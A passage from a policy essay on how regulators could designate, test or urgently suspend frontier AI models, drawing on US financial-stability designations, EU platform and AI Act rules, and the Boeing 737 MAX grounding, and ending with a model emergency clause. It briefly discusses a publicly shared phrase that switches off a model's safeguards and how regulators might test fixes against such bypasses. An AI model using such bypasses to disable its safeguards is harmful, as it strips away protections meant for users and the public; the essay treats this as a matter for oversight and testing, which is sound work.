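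This advantage depends on which company officials want to act against. They are freest to act against a powerful company that has fallen out with the government, and least likely to act against one whose chief executive helped write the government's policy. A powerful company also has a better chance of getting an order lifted. Anthropic was able to negotiate with Cabinet members and had its models back in 18 days. A start-up with one product and no contacts in Washington might have gone out of business in that time.

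### Which safeguards would help

Published reasons make favouritism harder to hide, because competitors and journalists can ask why a similar model was treated differently. Favouritism in lists of approved customers would also be harder to hide if officials published the conditions for joining and gave each rejected company a written reason. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) calls for similar openness about the White House's AI framework.

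Publication alone may not be enough to stop favouritism. In the tariff study, share prices rose by about 2% over five days when a company with poor political prospects won an exemption, but barely moved when a well-connected one did. Investors had apparently worked out which companies would win, but the favours continued. Someone also needs the power to investigate, as the inspector general had over the steel exemptions.

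A contact log would record each meeting, call and message between officials and companies about a rule or order, with the names, the date and what each side asked for. It would have settled whether Amazon's chief executive called the White House before the June order. For a general rule, the log could include any wording a company supplied, so readers could compare it with the final text. Officials could delay publishing entries that reveal a security flaw, provided an inspector general saw them immediately. But the log would miss conversations at state dinners unless officials reported them honestly.

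Outside testers can check whether a restricted model is really more dangerous than its competitors. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give Commerce's testing centre early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Such a centre could run the same tests on every developer's model before officials restrict one of them. But this one belongs to the department that sends the export-control letters, so officials could ignore an inconvenient result or keep it secret. A duty to publish the scores, or at least to send them to Congress, would make that harder. Auditors whom the companies choose and pay, as under the accord, could instead favour the companies.

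These safeguards matter more for AI than for tariffs, because nobody could repeat the tariff study with AI developers. Fotak and colleagues detected favouritism by comparing thousands of decisions, but the government may make only a handful about frontier models each year. With so few cases, chance could explain almost any pattern, so an investigator would have to rely on what officials wrote down and whom they spoke to.

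## What do systems that name firms under published criteria show?

Courts have upheld designations of firms under published criteria when the criterion was simple and the authority applied it as published, but have rejected them when the authority abandoned its own standards. EU judges also annulled the fee decisions for two designated companies because the European Commission had set a general method through the wrong kind of decision. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is also a designation system, but financial regulation and EU platform law are closer to what a permanent system for AI models would look like.

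### How the United States designates financial companies

In the 2008 crisis, trouble at large non-bank financial companies spread through the financial system. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can put a non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if distress at the company, or the nature and scale of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Secretary, must agree, according to the council's latest proposal in the Federal Register (2026).

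The Act lists ten factors for the council to weigh, such as a company's debts and its links to other large firms, but gives no thresholds for them. The council supplied some in guidance it adopted in 2012 after public comment. In the first stage of screening, it looked for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of these tests:

- $30 billion in credit default swaps (a kind of insurance against default) written on the company's debt;
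- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities;
- $20 billion in total debt;
- assets worth at least 15 times the company's equity;
- short-term debt equal to at least 10% of its assets.

The council used these thresholds only to select companies for a closer look, and it could also examine a company that met none of them. In the second stage, it studied the selected companies using mostly public and regulatory information. A company learned that it was under review only if it reached the third stage, an in-depth evaluation in which it could submit evidence and ask for a hearing.

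The insurer MetLife reached that stage in July 2013. Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) recounts in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that the company met the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council held a hearing in November 2014 and voted 9–1 to designate MetLife that December, 17 months after first notifying the company. The council also designated AIG, Prudential and GE Capital, but only MetLife sued, according to Business Insurance (2016).

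### Why MetLife won

The Dodd-Frank Act lets a company designated by the Financial Stability Oversight Council ask a federal district court to review whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious. In March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded MetLife's designation, mainly because the council had departed from its own guidance.

The guidance grouped the council's considerations into six categories. Three were for judging how much damage a company's distress could do: size, interconnectedness and how hard the company would be to replace. The other three were for judging how vulnerable the company was to distress: debt, the risk of running short of cash and the strength of existing regulation. When the council designated MetLife, it used all six categories to judge the damage and never assessed how likely distress was. *FCC v. Fox*, the 2009 ruling on changes of policy, allowed the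 council to change its approach if it acknowledged the change and gave good reasons, but the council insisted that nothing had changed.

In the guidance, the council also promised to find a threat only if the harm to financial markets would be severe enough to significantly damage the wider economy. In MetLife's case, the council added up what other firms had at stake but didn't estimate what they would lose. It noted, for example, that investors holding $30.6 billion of one type of security "could sustain losses". It also refused to subtract the $48.7 billion in assets that MetLife had pledged as collateral for its debts, because selling them in a rush could push down prices for everyone. Collyer accepted that this might happen but pointed out that the council had not measured this effect either.

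The council's lawyers argued that the analysis MetLife wanted would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard. Their objection was reasonable, because nobody can predict the losses from a financial crisis precisely. But the council had chosen its own standard, and it could have explained why rough estimates were enough to meet it.

An AI agency could easily make both mistakes. If it announced that it would judge models by what ordinary users can do with them, then designated one based on a test with safeguards switched off, it would have to explain the change. It would also err if it listed every harmful task a model could attempt without considering how many of those attempts safeguards or network defenders would stop.

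Collyer also ruled against the council because it had refused to consider what supervision would cost MetLife. The council had argued that Dodd-Frank didn't require it to. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency told to regulate power plants if "appropriate and necessary" could not ignore the cost. Dodd-Frank's wording is narrower, telling the council to consider any other "risk-related factors" it thinks appropriate. Collyer reasoned that cost was related to risk because billions of dollars in costs could make MetLife more vulnerable to distress. This is the weaker half of the ruling, since the statutory wording only partly supports it and the Federal Reserve had not yet set out what MetLife would have to do.

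No appeals court decided whether Collyer was right. A 2017 appeals ruling in the case was about unsealing documents. The council had appealed Collyer's decision, but the Trump administration settled the case in January 2018, leaving MetLife undesignated, according to Wikipedia's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. By then the council had released AIG and GE Capital, which had sold much of its business. It released Prudential, the last designated company, in October 2018.

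### How the guidance kept changing

The dispute over MetLife moved to the council's guidance. In 2019 the council adopted an activities-based approach, under which it would first ask other regulators to address risky practices across the market. It would designate a company only if that failed, and only after weighing costs against benefits and assessing how likely the company was to get into distress. It also dropped the numerical screening stage.

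In 2023, under the Biden administration, the council removed all three of these conditions. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) argued that waiting for other regulators could delay action against a threat, that nobody could estimate the costs and benefits reliably because crises are unpredictable, and that a published finding that a company was likely to fail could start a run on it. The council kept some protections, including a promise of at least 60 days' notice before it voted on whether to move a company to the in-depth stage. MetLife had received no notice before it reached that stage.

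In March 2026 the council proposed to restore the 2019 conditions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the council would focus on activities "rather than single out individual firms", according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. Less than three months later, the same administration singled out Anthropic, though it considered the danger in that case more urgent. Under the proposal's "off-ramp", the council would tell a company how it could avoid designation and give it time to act. The council was still working on the final text in July, and at its September 29 meeting it voted on its budget and minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

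Supporters of the change worry about abuse. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission and sits on the council, warned that designation could become a "weapon" for punishing companies that don't go along with officials' agenda (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance*, 2025). Others worry that the council will never act. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other advocacy groups, objects that the proposal would make risky companies harder to designate.

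So far the record supports the second worry more than the first. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the council has designated nobody in over a decade. Its designations committee is supposed to meet every quarter. CIGFO, a group of inspectors general, found in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, because the council had not selected any company for it to consider. The committee stayed idle even after the 2023 guidance made designation easier, though the audit covers only the first six months of that guidance.

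Other regulators may have dealt with the risks, so this inactivity doesn't prove that the council failed. But Congress hasn't repealed its power to designate firms, and no court has held that the council must use it. Because a designation needs the Treasury Secretary's vote, an administration that dislikes the system can spend its whole time in office without using it.

### How the EU designates online platforms

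The EU's Digital Services Act gives the European Commission much less choice. The Commission must designate any online platform that averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, as a "very large online platform". The company must then assess the risks its service poses to society, reduce them and pay for independent audits. Platforms had to publish their first user counts by February 17, 2023, and on April 25 the Commission designated 17 platforms and two search engines.

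Two of the named firms, both online shops, challenged the system before the EU's General Court and lost. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' listings make it a platform under the Act. It estimated from those sellers' share of its sales that about 30 million people used that part of its site. The Commission counted more than 83 million. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court held that Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' listings, so the Commission could count every visitor.

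Zalando also argued that the user threshold was vague, disproportionate and a breach of equal treatment. The court replied that marketplaces can help sell dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the EU population. According to Courthouse News, it accepted some uncertainty about what counts as a user, because the same definition has to work for shops and social networks, and thought a simple user threshold was reasonable given the risks. The Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* reports that Zalando said it would appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

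Pingen (2025), in *GC*, notes that Amazon had itself reported more than 45 million users. The company could not dispute that number, so it argued that the threshold violated equal treatment, the freedom to run a business and several other rights. When it sued in July 2023, Amazon complained that it was being singled out, since the Commission had not designated the biggest retailers in individual EU countries. In November 2025 the General Court rejected every argument. It held that the EU could include marketplaces above the threshold among the platforms that pose risks to society, and could treat them differently from smaller ones.

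Both equal-treatment arguments failed for much the same reason. The threshold was meant to limit harm that grows with the size of the audience. A shop and a social network with 50 million users each are comparable in that respect, while a shop with 5 million is not. The Commission didn't have to prove that Amazon was dangerous or compare it with each competitor. An AI company that an authority named under a published test-score threshold would have the same difficulty arguing unequal treatment, provided the score reasonably measured the danger.

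The designations remained in force during the lawsuits. Amazon briefly won permission to delay one duty, publishing a searchable archive of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024. The main ruling took 28 months.

### The supervisory fees

Meta and TikTok won a different kind of case in September 2025. The Commission charges designated companies an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them, and the fee depends partly on how many users each service has. For the 2023 fees, it counted users with a common method based on data from outside firms, and attached that method to the separate decision it sent each company.

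The General Court annulled both decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Digital Services Act required the Commission to adopt the method as a general rule, in a delegated act, because it was an essential part of the fee. The General Court found nothing wrong with a common method, and it kept the fees in place for up to twelve months so that the Commission could adopt one properly. A Commission spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that this was "a purely formal correction".

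The ruling matters more than that description suggests. When a method is set out only in individual decisions, each company learns of it when it gets the bill, and nobody else has had a chance to object. Zalando's case shows that the choice of method for counting users can change the total from 30 million to 83 million. Methods for counting training compute or scoring a hacking test can matter just as much to an AI developer.

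The General Court's ruling rests on the wording of the Digital Services Act, so it doesn't bar all EU authorities from developing a method case by case. US law is more permissive. Under the 1947 *Chenery* ruling, an agency that can both make rules and decide cases can usually announce a general policy while deciding one company's case. If Congress wanted to give AI developers the same protection, it would have to write it into the statute.

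### Article 52 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines an automatic presumption with designation. A model trained with more computation than the threshold in Article 51 counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. *Article 52* sets out the procedure.

The provider can submit its arguments with the notification it must send within two weeks. The arguments must be based on the model's specific characteristics. The company in the earlier example, whose model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, might show that an inefficient training run had produced a model far behind the leading ones. The provider has to make the case, and the Commission rejects arguments that aren't "sufficiently substantiated". Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

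The Commission can also designate a model that a provider failed to report, or one that is below the threshold but that it considers equally risky under the Act's other criteria. A model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive, according to the Commission's FAQ. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation based on those criteria, but only for detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses to lift the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

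On a plain reading, this right to reassessment doesn't cover a provider whose model is above the compute threshold and whose arguments the Commission has rejected. That provider could still challenge the rejection in court, but Article 52 gives it no later opportunity to show that better models have overtaken its own.

The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a list, a designation decision or a successful rebuttal. Providers may well have notified the Commission, since notifications don't have to be public. The system is also young. The rules have applied since August 2025, but companies had until August 2026 to comply, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported.

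| | US Financial Stability Oversight Council | EU Digital Services Act | EU AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Distress or activities that could threaten US financial stability | 45 million monthly users in the EU | A compute threshold, or equivalent capabilities or impact |
| Who decides | Two-thirds of the council, including the Treasury Secretary | European Commission, which must designate | The threshold creates a presumption; the Commission judges rebuttals and may designate other models |
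| Hearing | Written evidence and a hearing before the final vote | The company reports its own numbers; it gets 10 working days to respond if the Commission relies on other data | Written arguments with the notification; reassessment of some designations after six months |
| Time taken | 17 months for MetLife | About ten weeks from the first user counts to designation | Two weeks to notify; no deadline for the Commission |
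| Outcome in court | MetLife's designation rescinded in 2016; appeal settled in 2018 | Zalando and Amazon lost in 2025; fee decisions for Meta and TikTok annulled | No known case |

### What would work for AI models

A published numerical threshold that companies apply to themselves would be the easiest part of these systems to transfer to AI regulation. It made the EU's platform designations far quicker than MetLife's, and the court accepted it without requiring the Commission to prove that each company was dangerous. A duty to designate every company above the threshold also gives officials less room to exempt companies they favor. If the law still allowed exceptions, it could require officials to publish a reason for each one.

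The number of users is a poor criterion for AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before it has a single customer, for instance if someone steals it. That criterion suits a law about the spread of illegal content, because a platform does more of that harm as its audience grows. A threshold for AI would have to use training compute or a test score, and those go out of date much faster. A tenth of the EU's population will be a large audience for decades, while a model passed the UK's hardest hacking test the first time one tried it.

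The MetLife ruling is more relevant when tests change often. An authority that changes its test every few months could easily judge one model by the old version and its competitor by the new one. It would need to record which version it used and explain any departure from it. The fee rulings suggest that the authority should adopt each version as a general rule before applying it to anyone, although that makes updating slower. A statute could reduce the delay by requiring a general rule only for the method of building and scoring tests, so that the authority could replace individual tasks without making a new rule.

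The finance council's long investigation would not transfer well to AI. MetLife changed little as an insurer during the 17 months, but AI models change faster. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and by December 1 the UK's testers had reported on two successors that were more powerful. A review as long as MetLife's would probably finish after the developer had replaced the model, and even the six-month wait under Article 52 may be too long for reassessment to be of much use.

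Officials could designate the developer instead of the model. A company usually outlasts its models, so officials could take several months over the designation and then apply its duties to every later model that met a published test. This would resemble the firm-based rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, with a formal decision and a right to contest it. It would miss a new developer that released a very dangerous model before being designated. An automatic presumption like the AI Act's would work better for such a developer because it needs no prior decision.

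The off-ramp in the finance council's 2026 proposal would also suit AI, since a developer can sometimes fix a model's safeguards in days. Officials would have to describe the problem and the steps that would solve it. Anthropic's side said the first call about Fable 5 lacked this information. The steps should become public once the flaw is fixed, so competitors can see what officials asked for and expect the same treatment.

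How strict the duties can be depends on how long a legal challenge takes. In all three systems, designation mainly brings supervision, and the company can keep operating while it sues. Amazon had to comply for more than two years before it got a ruling, but its store stayed open. If designation kept a model off the market, a developer that won after 28 months would have a model that few people still wanted.

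## How can a law allow for emergencies and still last?

A law can allow for emergencies by letting officials suspend one model immediately, as long as each suspension ends within weeks unless they justify it again. Congress should grant this power so that it outlasts an election, because a new administration can easily discard AI rules made by the executive branch alone. There is a precedent in aviation, where US regulators in 2019 grounded one type of aircraft three days after a crash and later wrote a public rule for its return.

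### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

An order against one model is easiest to defend when the danger appears after release, the evidence concerns only that model, and there is no time to write a rule. Suppose someone finds a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards and posts it online, where anyone can copy it. Officials know that this model is unsafe but have no such evidence about its competitors, which use different filters. A general rule would either restrict those competitors without evidence against them or describe the fault so narrowly that it covered only this model.

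The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced a similar problem in March 2019. A Boeing 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia the previous October, killing all 189 people on board, and on March 10 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA at first insisted the aircraft was safe while dozens of other countries grounded it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). On March 13 President Trump announced that the United States would ground it too (Reints, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, 2019).

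The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), takes up about two pages of the Federal Register. The agency relied on a statute that lets it issue immediately effective orders in a safety emergency. It acted on limited evidence. Wreckage from the second crash showed how the plane was configured just after take-off, and satellite data gave a better picture of its path. Both suggested similarities with the first crash. The FAA did not claim to know the cause, but said the two crashes might share one.

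The order covered two closely related versions of one aircraft. Airlines could keep flying older 737s, and Boeing could keep selling everything else. Planes already in the air could land as planned. With special permits, operators could fly empty planes to storage and Boeing could test a new design in flight. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had no such allowance at first, and Rozenshtein pointed out that barring the company's foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

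Anyone with a "substantial interest" in the FAA's order could challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. An AI law with the same wording would probably let both the developer and a customer such as Legion sue.

The statute also required the FAA to begin a proceeding about the emergency at once, and the emergency order led to a public rule. The agency proposed the rule in August 2020, considered public comments and issued the final version that November, according to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). Owners had to correct the fault before flying again, and airlines had to train their pilots and carry out maintenance.

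This precedent is less helpful on timing. The grounding had no expiry date, and the FAA spent 20 months reviewing the flight control system. Unlike an airliner, an AI model would be obsolete after that long. The FAA also had two crashes to investigate and an approved design to check the aircraft against. An AI regulator that waited for comparable evidence would act too late, so it would have to rely on tests and would be more likely to make mistakes.

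### Surviving a lawsuit and surviving an election

A measure can be legally secure and still disappear when a new president takes office. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No court struck it down, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

The AI Diffusion Rule looked sturdier because it was a full regulation under ECRA, the export-control statute. Commerce published it on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. It limited chip exports and required a licence to send the weights of some advanced models abroad. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the licence requirement for weights covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights and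 any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could send weights to most of the world without a licence if the receiving facility was secure enough.

Supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule thought its strict controls would preserve America's lead in computing power. Seven Republican senators replied that the rule would push buyers towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule.

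Accounts differ on whether that announcement ended the rule. Rozenshtein incorrectly wrote that Trump had rescinded it immediately on returning to office. In the web version of its press release, Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF it said it had "initiated" one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

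Commerce had sent a final rule to the White House for review that February but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster confirms that the new rule removed the control on model weights but kept a few other provisions.

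When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, a published, general control on model weights was still on the books. It would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 over the internet, but it was the start of a general rule for advanced models, and the department chose not to build on it.

Commerce has repeatedly suspended another export rule, which extended restrictions on listed foreign firms to companies they own. It first did so during trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) shows that in November 2026, Commerce extended the suspension to January 2027 without asking for public comment, citing ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act.

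That exemption makes export rules hard to challenge in court but politically fragile. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, insurers successfully sued the government for dropping a rule without good reasons. Nobody can bring that kind of claim when Commerce drops a rule under ECRA. Supporters of an ordinary regulation have more protection, because the agency normally has to propose the repeal, answer comments and defend its reasons.

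Repealing a statute is harder still. Both houses of Congress must agree, and if the president vetoes the repeal, two-thirds of each house must vote to override. Under the Senate's long-standing rules, 41 of its 100 members can usually block a bill, so a party can win the presidency and both houses and still be unable to repeal a law it dislikes. The same obstacles also make such a law hard to pass.

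Even a statute depends on officials to enforce it. In January 2025, three days after the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he later extended the delay several times. The financial stability council has left its power to designate companies unused for years. Congress can reduce this risk by giving developers duties that apply without an official's decision, such as reporting dangerous incidents. It can't do the same with an emergency power, because someone must decide to use it.

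### Secret rules and the idea of law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king named Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, for instance by deciding each case separately, keeping his code secret and ignoring the code once he has published it. Fuller concluded that rules should be general, public, clear, reasonably stable and free of contradictions. They should apply to future conduct and demand only what people can do, and officials should follow them as announced. He saw this as a kind of bargain, in which citizens obey the rules and the government judges them by those same rules.

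The secret threshold under Executive Order 14409 might be general, since officials may apply one score to every developer. But they could also change the score or make an exception without anyone outside the process noticing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is general or meets Fuller's other requirements.

A confidential letter to one company raises different problems. Anthropic could tell from the letter what it had to stop doing, but not how to get the restriction lifted. The company also couldn't separate foreign users from Americans in time, so the letter conflicted with Fuller's rule against demanding the impossible. If Anthropic had kept the letter confidential, nobody else could have known what the government had forbidden.

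An order can single out a company and still respect the rule of law. Courts give orders to named people every day by applying published rules. An emergency order on an AI model could meet Fuller's requirements in the same way if a published law determined when officials could issue one.

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Fuller's requirements make rules effective without making them good, because a wicked government could follow them. Similarly, a compute threshold in an AI law can be public, clear and stable and still miss the most dangerous model. Stability also conflicts with the need to replace tests as models improve. But publishing each new test with a start date would let developers plan while still allowing the standard to change.

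Clear rules may also help a law survive politically. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", apparently not even the administration. He compares AI companies to the cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer predictable regulation to unpredictable enforcement. If he is right, a clear law could win defenders among the companies it regulates.

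### Proposals since June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a system modelled on the FAA, with mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated research that could speed up those dangers. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds. Either a public agency or private testers under government inspection could run the tests. Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism but doesn't describe an appeal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance.

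Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. His essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) also posted, proposes that the government certify private auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Certification could be compulsory, or it could bring benefits such as protection from some lawsuits. He argues that private auditors could pay technical experts more than the government can, and that the weights of future models may change daily, leaving no fixed model to license. He acknowledges that holding companies to standards they wrote themselves is a weakness. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which has an interest in the outcome.

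Some bills in Congress point in this direction. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, includes independent verification organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, whose author works for the group that developed the idea. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside experts would judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits, according to an essay in Fortune (2026). This goes further than checking whether a company keeps its promises, which might themselves be too weak. Neither kind of audit is designed for a newly discovered flaw that needs an urgent response. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models comes closer to an emergency power.

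The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls on Congress to consider an independent authority that would test and perhaps license models. It doubts that current agencies could do this, noting that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff. It also asks who would have the final say if testers and a developer disagreed. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set "meaningful standards and a defined process" but leaves the details open.

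Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control under 0Y521 without a new law, once officials know which technical features worry them. 0Y521 is a temporary category in the export regulations for items that have no permanent classification yet. Commerce used it in 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images. Such controls normally last a year unless Commerce extends them. A 0Y521 control would be considerably better than a letter because it would be public, general and temporary. But companies still couldn't challenge Commerce's reasons under the APA, and Commerce would still have to show that remote access is an export.

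| Proposal | Who decides | Main evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The government | Outside tests for four dangers | None described |
| Ball, in Hyperdimensional | Private auditors certified by the government | Audits against the company's own framework | None described |
| Brennan Center | An independent authority | Its own tests and standards set by Congress | None described |
| Rozenshtein | Left to Congress | Standards set by Congress | Left to Congress |
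| Mayer Brown | Commerce | Published technical features | No APA review |

Others oppose any licensing of AI models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues for regulating how people use AI and making developers disclose information, and warns that licensing could do more harm than the risks it is meant to reduce. Regulating use works well when the user is a bank or a hospital, but a foreign intelligence service will ignore the rules, so limiting its access may be the only option. The opponents' argument is stronger against permanent licensing. Ball, who is not against all certification, points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months, and that restricting access to a few approved customers gives more power to already powerful organisations. A short suspension after release would do much less of this damage than requiring a licence for every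 new model.

### A model clause

Congress could write an emergency power with the following terms. The time limits are judgement calls, but they are short enough to matter for a product that may be outdated within months.

1. **Published trigger.** The agency may suspend access to a released model if evidence indicates that users can get help from it that would make a catastrophe substantially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The agency must publish the kinds of test result it will treat as sufficient evidence.
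2. **Written finding.** The suspension begins when the developer receives a signed statement of the danger, the evidence and the reasons a narrower measure would not work. The agency publishes the statement within 48 hours, without details that would help someone exploit the flaw.
3. **Comparison.** Within five days, the agency tries the same test on the most similar models and publishes the results. It must treat models with the same result alike or explain the difference.
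4. **Short expiry.** The suspension ends after 14 days. The agency may renew it once, for 30 days, after showing the developer the unclassified evidence and considering its reply. A longer restriction needs a court's approval or a general rule.
5. **Conditions for lifting.** Within three days of the order, the agency states what the developer must show to regain access. It tests a proposed fix within three days of receiving it.
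6. **Fast review.** Anyone with a substantial interest may petition a federal appeals court, which must rule within ten days. The suspension continues in the meantime unless the court halts it.

The trigger gives developers notice and stops officials from using the power in a contract dispute. It uses the scale of harm from California's SB 53 and describes the harm instead of a particular test, so it can cover unforeseen abilities but is less precise than a test score. Agreeing on the test results would take months, but the agency would do that before an emergency. The clause would also avoid most of the difficulty with the major questions doctrine, because Congress would have granted the power in plain words. It would need to explicitly cover remote access and state that ECRA's exemption from court review does not apply.

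A written finding makes officials commit to a reason before lawyers can improve it. Writing it might take a few hours on the first day, the most serious delay in the clause. The FAA wrote a two-page finding three days after a crash, and an AI agency could prepare a form in advance. If a flaw were spreading by the minute, officials could ask the developer to pause the model while they wrote the finding.

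Comparing the suspended model with competitors' models protects against favouritism and tests the agency's evidence. If a much weaker model gives the same help, the suspension achieves little. The agency can run the comparison after the suspension begins, so it causes no delay, but it does take testers away from checking the fix. The agency will also need early access to competitors' models, or it could miss the deadline.

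With an expiry date, officials have to act to keep a restriction, whereas under the June letter Anthropic had to persuade them to remove it. The notice before renewal follows the *Hesai* ruling on what a named company is entitled to see. The drawback is that officials have to prepare a renewal by the end of the 14 days, while the danger may still exist, and a careless agency could let the suspension lapse and a dangerous model return. An agency could also abuse the power by suspending a model repeatedly, so a second suspension of the same model on the same evidence should need a judge's permission in advance.

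Conditions for lifting give the developer something definite to fix. For a known bypass, the agency might require 300 attempts in a row to fail. If the bypass still worked 1% of the time, the chance of that happening would be only

0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

The agency should vary the attempts, since a filter could block the reported wording and miss a close variant. The clause allows three days to write the conditions because writing them takes time and officials may not understand the flaw on the first day. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it did not yet know what repairs it would require. The agency should also be able to revise the conditions if it explains what it has learned.

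Fast review lets a court rule before the order expires, but the ten days would be demanding for everyone. Some of the officials who understand the flaw would have to help government lawyers instead of testing repairs, and a ruling made that quickly may be wrong. A later claim for compensation would let a court examine the order more carefully.

Under this clause, Commerce could probably still have suspended Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, if the NSA had found that the bypass gave users dangerous help. The comparison would have been due by June 17. Because much weaker models could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, officials would have needed evidence that a larger breach was possible. Without a renewal, the suspension would have ended on June 26, four days before Lutnick lifted the controls.
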